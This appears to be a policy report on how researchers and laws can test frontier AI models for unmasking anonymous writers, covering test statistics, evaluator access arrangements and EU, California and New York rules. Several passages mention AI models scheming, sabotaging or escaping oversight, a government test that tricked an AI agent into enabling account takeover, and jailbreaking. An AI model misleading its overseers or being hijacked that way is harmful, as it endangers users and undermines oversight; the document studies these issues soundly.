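They then hold the model and its settings constant. Recording the exact model ID, such as claude-fable-5-2, is safer than recording a product name, because OpenAI has used the name GPT-5.6 Sol for two versions at once. They also need to record the reasoning setting, the tools, any standing instructions, whether they used the app or the API, and the date, because safeguards can change within days. In the Fable 5 card's changelog, dated two days after release, Anthropic noted that the earlier text had described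 the initial version of its safeguards on AI development.

The texts must have known authors and be new to the model. The researcher could ask 300 volunteers for one unpublished piece each and remove names and file data. The volunteers should resemble the people at risk. A sample of bloggers would overstate the model's danger to ordinary employees. Volunteers should also know that the developer may keep a copy of their text. The developer of Fable 5.2 stores customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring unless they have a special arrangement.

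The wording of the request matters too. According to Help Net Security, the two 5.2 models were more likely than other recent Claude models to say they suspected a test, and Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. Asking plainly who wrote a text is better than announcing an experiment, and it doesn't hint that the author is famous.

To measure how much the new model adds, the researcher could give the same 300 texts to two baselines, an older model and people with a search engine. If the new model names 60 authors and the older one 36, the rates are 20 and 12 percent. Treating the two as separate samples gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of about 2 to 14 percentage points. The new model is probably better, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

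Repeating the test on several days guards against being misled by a sudden change like the collapse in Stevens's success rate. Five runs on 300 texts produce 1,500 answers but still cover only 300 writers, so the analysis should not treat the answers as 1,500 independent observations.

The results should list refusals separately. If the new model names the right writer for 60 texts, names the wrong one for 90 and refuses the other 150, it is right on 20 percent of all texts and 40 percent of those it answers. The report should include both figures, but neither shows how accurate the model would be if it never refused, because it may have refused the hardest texts. The wrong names matter as much as the right ones because they could lead to false accusations.

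The report should also state the testers' expertise and funding, whether anyone independent reviewed the work, and how readers can send corrections, as Staufer and colleagues recommend. Of the 20 evaluation reports they examined, 12 gave some information about the testers' expertise and only three gave any about their background.

Before publishing, the researcher should send the method and results to the developer. The developer may spot a mistake, such as attributing a filter's response to the model, and gets a chance to change its safeguards. The researcher should set a publication date in advance so that the developer can't delay publication indefinitely.

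### Successes and failures

A success proves an ability only if neither luck nor memory can explain it. If a model has to pick each text's author from 40 employees, random guessing would get 7 or 8 of 300 texts right, so eight correct names are no evidence of ability. If the author could be anyone who writes in English, even a few correct names are unlikely to be luck.

Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. Three successes are enough to establish that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent.

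Failures can only limit how common success might be. If a model has probability p of succeeding on each of n independent trials, the chance that it fails every time is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent. For 300 trials, it is 0.00994, or just under 1 percent. The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Independent trials, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
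|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A limit of 1 percent may not be very reassuring for a popular product, because a million such requests could still produce nearly 10,000 correct identifications.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 texts came from 30 writers, ten from each, and the model recognizes either all of a writer's texts or none of them. The researcher would then have closer to 30 trials, and an upper limit of 9.5 percent.

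The limit applies only to the method and the kind of people tested. A researcher who tested Fable 5.2 on unfamiliar Reddit users at a lower reasoning setting would have reported that it identified none of them, although it could name some at the highest setting. The UK institute similarly warned that it thought its measurements of how long a hacking task models can complete understated what the newest models could do. It had capped the models at 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments they read and write) to make comparison easier, but it has used up to 100 million in experiments.

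A test can also be too easy. METR estimated that Mythos Preview had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long, so METR couldn't measure the upper end with any precision.

Outside researchers can show that a developer missed an ability much more easily than they can show that it missed none.

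### Who has privileged access

Anthropic has the broadest arrangement. In October 2026 it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models as still off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

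This is the top tier of three. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Bottom-tier evaluators need Anthropic's permission to publish. Yet Anthropic lists freedom to publish without prior restrictions as one of four conditions for evaluating leading models, along with expertise, independence and sufficient access, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

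OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. The agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 are narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with staff "based on what each evaluation needs". The terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* show how specific those evaluations are.

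| Evaluator | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data or details of model design |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Four months; restrictions on using staff conversations |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a broader second study not yet agreed |
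| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms matter most for finding unpublished tests. If an employee mentioned that a colleague had once measured how well a model could identify authors, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm a finding, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions, though readers might not learn what the finding was.

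Staff may also be slow to volunteer information. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list. None of the four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots", which is the purpose of a search for coverage gaps. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

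Companies have reason to be cautious about giving outsiders access to unreleased models, because each outsider is another possible target for attackers. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Government institutes usually get access before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates the company's models on hacking, chemical and biological risks, and other national security matters. CAISI also attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. It found two previously unknown flaws and combined them with a trick that misleads the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the systems the agent was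 using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in.

### Whether any arrangement covers privacy inference

None of these arrangements mentions privacy inference in its published terms. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent dealt with privacy, but the harm came from breaking into accounts rather than from inferring anything about the user.

Outside evaluators mostly recheck risks that the developers already take seriously, as they did in earlier tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI lists independent assessments of long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, escaping oversight, laboratory planning and hacking. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes work on GPT-5.6 Sol covering strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. No title on METR's list of publications up to November 2026 concerns identifying people. An evaluator may have informally tested whether a model could identify people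 from a few photos or anonymous texts, but nobody with privileged access has published such a result.

Transluce comes closest in method, because it is looking for gaps in what OpenAI tests. But it is examining tests of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, and a model that names an anonymous writer on request may be behaving as intended. METR's position at Anthropic is more promising. Its remit includes risks and company practices, so it could presumably ask whether staff have ever measured the model's ability to identify authors. It could not look for real cases of stalking in customers' conversations, because it has no access to customer data. That restriction protects privacy, but it means only Anthropic can count how often its customers misuse the ability.

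### METR's speed-up estimate and the Mythos 5.2 card

In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic said it did not believe internal use of the model had doubled the pace of its AI research. METR had published its own estimate days earlier, after working with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29. The two documents allow a rare comparison between a company's judgment and an outside estimate of nearly the same thing.

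METR started from an index that combines the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, quotes METR's result that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thought capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving at about twice the earlier rate, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

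The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Mowshowitz points out that someone with only the public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. The results from the unreleased models made that argument hard to maintain, and Anthropic also described the trend as a change of slope in the Mythos 5.2 card.

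Internal access also helped METR investigate what caused the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and it attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. In informal Slack polls, staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

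METR's estimate doesn't quite refute the card. Anthropic's statement concerned the speed-up from using AI, while METR's factor of 1.9 covers every cause. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. At the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives about 2.4, which is above Anthropic's threshold of 2. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic already appeared to have crossed that threshold.

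The evidence against Anthropic's August risk report is stronger. METR compared the public version with a private one and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An outsider with only the public report could not have established this. In its September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic described the model's effect on research speed as in line with current trends and cited METR's testing as consistent with its assessment. That assessment covered only one model, while METR's November estimate followed the whole series, so METR could detect that the trend had changed.

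Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from its report of about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it access and free use of their models. It also named weaknesses in its estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate real progress, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

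McCandlish's argument has some force for research methods, because a full account of what sped up the work would be useful to competitors. It would be a much weaker reason to redact a test of privacy inference, because reporting that a model identified 20 percent of 300 volunteers gives competitors no method they could copy.

### Terms of service, legal protection and reporting

Researchers who rely on public access must accept the developer's terms, which can forbid part of a test. In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred users from bypassing its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy barred jailbreaking without its permission. A researcher can probably ask a model who wrote a volunteer's text without breaking either rule, but using a jailbreak to get past a refusal probably breaks both. The terms therefore interfere most with tests of what a model could do if its developer hadn't trained it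 to refuse.

A company can also suspend a researcher's account without going to court. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5.2 check for patterns of misuse across many requests, and 300 attempts to identify anonymous writers could easily resemble a real campaign to expose people. Researchers could reduce the risk of suspension by asking permission first, but that would let the company choose who tests its models.

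US law gives outside researchers limited protection. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy covers research on security flaws, and a model's ability to recognize a text's author isn't a flaw in the usual sense. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright-law exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI, largely because it thought the obstacles came from the companies' control of their platforms. Privacy law can also cause problems if the researcher uses texts from people who haven't agreed to take part.

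A group led by the researcher Shayne Longpre proposed a partial solution in 2024. Companies would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise is probably more useful day to day, because testers are much more likely to lose an account than to be sued.

Employees who talk to outside evaluators take a different risk, since they could lose their jobs. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees less willing to mention unpublished tests.

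Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. Companies' first reporting programs were mainly for security bugs. When OpenAI launched its public bug bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with the model's output and directed those reports to a separate form. Anthropic's 2024 program paid people to find jailbreaks that worked across many forbidden subjects. Neither program was a natural place to report an ability that needs no jailbreak, such as working out who wrote an anonymous complaint about a manager. A useful channel would accept reports of abilities as well as broken safeguards, and the company would give researchers a named contact and tell them whether it plans to test for the problem.

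Deciding when to publish is also harder than with a security bug. Researchers normally keep such a bug private until the company has fixed it, because publishing early would help attackers. A developer can make a model refuse more often, but it can't easily remove the model's ability to recognize authors by their writing. A long delay also leaves anonymous writers unaware of a risk they could reduce. It seems a sensible compromise to give the developer a short time to respond, then publish the overall results without the exact prompts. Researchers should also send the report to other developers whose models may have the same ability. Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI before publishing, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon had also named more than a third of the reviewers.

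## What the law requires developers to assess and publish

Outside researchers can show that a model has an ability, but unlike governments, they can't make its developer test for it or publish the result. The European Union and California already require the largest developers to assess some risks and report on them, and a similar law takes effect in New York on January 1, 2027. These laws focus mainly on disasters, so they do much less about privacy inference.

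Suppose a company is about to release a model that can identify the authors of 30 percent of anonymous posts in some online communities, roughly the rate Claude Fable 5.2 achieved on Reddit comments. Nobody at the company has measured this ability. The company will sell the model in Europe, California and New York, and it is large enough for every law below to apply.

| Law | In force in December 2026 | Must the company test for it? | Must it tell a regulator? | Must it publish anything about it? |
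|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through its Code of Practice | Yes | Only if it judges the risk "systemic" | It must describe how it looked for risks | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, starts January 1, 2027 | No | No | No |
| US federal law | No equivalent statute | No | No | No |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Yes | It probably has to assess the risk, but not measure the ability | Only in some cases | No |

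### The EU's four risks and the duty to look for more

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, summarizes the duties as evaluating the models, assessing and reducing "systemic risks", reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure. Under the Act's timetable, these duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

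Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice. According to CSET, regulators will assume that a company following the Code is complying with the Act, while other companies have to prove it another way. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused.

Signatories must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
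- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

This is close to the categories in developers' own safety frameworks, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's don't list manipulation. frontierrisk reports in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that both companies have published separate frameworks for complying with the Code and California's law. A reader who checks only their main frameworks may therefore get an incomplete picture.

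The Code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, starting with a list of risks that the model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must draw on the Code's examples, which include risks to privacy, personal data and freedom of expression. They must also consider what they know about similar models, which would now include the finding by Desai and colleagues that several leading models can name anonymous authors. Our company would struggle to defend a list that omitted privacy, but a list that mentioned only leaks of training data would still miss author identification.

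The company next decides which risks on its list are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through products and services that use the model. Under the Act's definition, that impact can come from harm to fundamental rights.

Author identification fits parts of this well. The ability seems to depend on an advanced model, since DeepSeek's model did far worse than Fable 5.2. The Code also lists features that make a risk more likely to be systemic, such as harm that is hard to reverse, happens quickly or grows with the number of users. All of those apply to unmasking people. The fit is weakest on the size of the impact, since a typical case hurts one person and nobody knows how many cases there are. The company itself makes the initial decision about whether the risk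 is systemic, and it could defend either answer.

The Code's requirements for testing, release and independent evaluation apply only if the company judges the risk systemic. It must then run state-of-the-art tests, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. It must normally also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards against that risk. It can't retaliate against evaluators for publishing if they follow certain rules, and it usually can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms would suit a study of author identification very well.

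The company may still have to report some cases after the harm. If a signatory learns that its model was involved in someone's death, it must normally report this within 10 days. It has 15 days for serious harm to someone's health or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a stalker used the model to find a victim and then attacked her, the company could therefore have to report it, even if it had never tested the model for this. But it would have to report only if it learned of the model's involvement, and victims often don't know how they were found.

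### What the AI Office gets and what the public gets

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable. It also includes all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, a description of how testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company must send the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. It can send the report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. For its most capable models, the company must normally send an update at least every six months.

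The report must also describe how the company searched for risks beyond the standard four. If our company had overlooked author identification, an official who knew the research could notice and ask about it. Of everything in these laws, this requirement gives a regulator the best chance to catch the gap before release.

The public is entitled to much less. Signatories have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information and anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards. The summary must give high-level results of the risk assessment, but the Code doesn't specifically require it to list the risks the company considered and rejected. Someone who reads only the summary therefore can't tell whether our company rejected author identification for a good reason or never thought of it.

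A company could choose to publish this. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy for developers who want to follow the Code. In one version, the developer promises to explain in its model cards which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one.

### Whether Google wrote its 217-page report for the EU

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) appears to have been written with the Code in mind. Its title is similar to the Code's name for the report to the AI Office, and its main risk chapters cover the same four risks as the Code. It also has sections on elicitation and independent testing, which the Code requires in the Model Report.

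The wording of Google's safety framework is better evidence. In the April 2026 version, Google plans to reassess a model if new abilities could undermine "the justification for why the risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The Code, published the year before, uses almost the same words to define when a company must update its report, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The newsletter frontierrisk also describes the framework as showing how Google carries out some of its regulatory obligations.

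In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Google gives a different reason for the report's length, saying that managing the risks of fast-improving models requires more transparency and accountability to the public. Google DeepMind presents its safety reports as the full results of its evaluations. Both motives could be real, since a company that has to write a long report for a regulator can publish much of it with little extra work.

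Google probably sent the AI Office a different version of the document from the one it published. Mowshowitz complains that Google describes its safeguards vaguely to protect trade secrets, and the Code doesn't allow companies to redact the AI Office's copy for that reason. The published version's 217 pages go well beyond the summary the Code requires companies to publish. So EU law probably influenced what Google assessed and how it organized the report, but Google seems to have chosen to publish more than it had to.

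### California's definition of catastrophe

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first such law in the United States. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

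The definition of "catastrophic risk" has two parts, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The model must contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of these ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
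- by carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form from another source. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators added this exception while revising the bill. They also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into this one.

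Naming the author of an anonymous post falls outside this definition, however much harm it does. If a government used our company's model to unmask a thousand critics and then tortured 60 of them, the harm would exceed the threshold of 50 serious injuries. But the model would only have answered questions from human officials, which isn't one of the listed ways. An AI agent that unmasked people and blackmailed them on its own would be committing extortion, but even that would count only if a single incident led to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

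The exception for public information probably wouldn't matter here, because the link between the post and the author's name is not public, even if both are.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators and respond to incidents. With each new model, they must publish a transparency report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. They must also send a state agency a confidential summary of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

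Developers must list in the transparency report any general restrictions on how people may use the model, and some of these could concern privacy. For example, a developer that forbids customers to unmask anonymous writers has to publish that rule, but it doesn't have to disclose whether the model is good at unmasking them.

Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and they must keep the full version for five years. This is better than removing text without notice, because readers can see that something is missing. It doesn't help with author identification, since a company can leave the subject out without redacting anything.

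The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company classed as a large developer. A company can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions to find violations.

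SB 53's whistleblower rules have the same limits. They protect certain safety staff who report either a violation of SB 53 or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who revealed an unpublished test of author identification would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### New York and Washington

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and a substantial amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act largely into line with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine expected in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), when the amendment was still a bill.

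The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, requires nearly the same publications and allows redactions on the same grounds. The result for our company is therefore the same. The two laws differ mainly in enforcement.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
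| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York's law may be easier to extend than California's. From 2028, New York's new office will publish an annual report that can recommend changes to any part of the law and include whatever the office considers relevant to the safety of these models. The office could therefore propose adding privacy inference, though the legislature would have to agree. California also requires a yearly review, but it covers only the definitions of which models and developers the law applies to, not the kinds of harm.

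Congress has passed no equivalent law, and the federal government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements. After the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the government set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The day before Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, technology executives signed an accord at the White House pledging to police the risks of their own systems. Neither arrangement legally requires our company to test for author identification.

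A federal law could also remove existing duties, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A weak national standard could therefore leave Californians with less information than they get now. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to using SB 53 as the model for a national law for this reason. A federal law that copied SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would also exclude privacy inference nationwide.

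### Where data protection law reaches further

Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organization to carry out an impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. This requirement does not depend on a minimum number of deaths. The assessment describes the processing, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to the people concerned and the measures to reduce them.

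An anonymous post can be personal data if someone could identify the writer. Under the GDPR's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, this depends on the means people are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified many forum users cheaply, so a post that was effectively anonymous in 2020 may be personal data now. As models improve, the GDPR therefore covers more text, even if the law doesn't change.

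Our company would probably need an impact assessment for its chatbot, which uses new technology to process huge amounts of personal data. It must also review the assessment when the risk changes, and a new ability to name anonymous writers looks like such a change. This duty is stronger than any in the American laws. Failing to carry out a required assessment can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

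The GDPR is still a poor substitute for a required capability test. A company could write in its assessment that the risk of identification is moderate without measuring that risk. The company doesn't have to publish the assessment. It has to consult the data protection authority in advance only if a high risk would remain despite its safeguards, though the authority can ask to see the assessment at any time.

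Responsibility can also be unclear. The GDPR puts most duties on whoever decides why and how to process the data. If a manager asks a model who wrote an anonymous complaint, the manager's employer has probably made that decision and needs a lawful basis for the processing. The developer has its own duties for training the model and running the service, but it could argue that it didn't choose this use. If it publishes the model's weights, it doesn't process the requests of people who run their own copies.

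The GDPR also does little to protect people outside Europe. It usually does not apply when an American employer uses an American company's model to identify an American worker.

### Narrow lists and what they leave out

Narrow lists have the advantage of clarity. A developer that must assess four named risks knows what to do, and a regulator can check whether it did. If the law instead required tests for every serious harm, an honest company could spend months testing and still face a penalty for a harm nobody had thought of, while a careless one could comply by running a long list of superficial tests.

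Regulators also have limited staff, so it makes sense for them to concentrate on disasters that could kill thousands of people, especially when other laws already deal with stalking, harassment and misuse of personal data. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under the rules. They wanted the Commission to enforce these duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models.

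If legislators had insisted on a longer list, California might also have had no law, since Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 before signing SB 53.

The main argument against narrow lists is that developers already tested for most of the listed risks. According to SB 53's findings, the major companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The law usefully makes that practice compulsory and more consistent, but it adds the least for the risks companies were testing least. Laws against stalking don't make up for this, because they punish the stalker after the harm and don't require anyone to find out beforehand what the model can do.

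A narrow list may make the gap worse. Staff who face legal deadlines for weapons and hacking tests will probably do those before an optional test of author identification. SB 53 also penalizes companies for breaking their own frameworks, so a cautious lawyer might advise against adding a promise about privacy. The penalty might not apply to such a promise, because the law defines a framework as a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but leaving the promise out would be safer for the company.

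The EU requires companies to assess a short fixed list of risks and to look for others, which seems better than either a closed list or an unlimited duty to test. Companies also have a lighter option for the additional risks, since they can set another standard of acceptability where capability thresholds don't suit the risk. But the company decides which additional risks count, and the public may never see its reasoning.

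Lawmakers could fix part of this by requiring companies to publish the risks they considered and rejected, with a sentence or two explaining each decision. Signatories to the Code already have to tell the AI Office how they searched for risks, so this would take them little extra work. Some companies would write something vague, such as "privacy: considered, not systemic", but even that would give a researcher who had measured how well a model identifies authors a specific claim to challenge.
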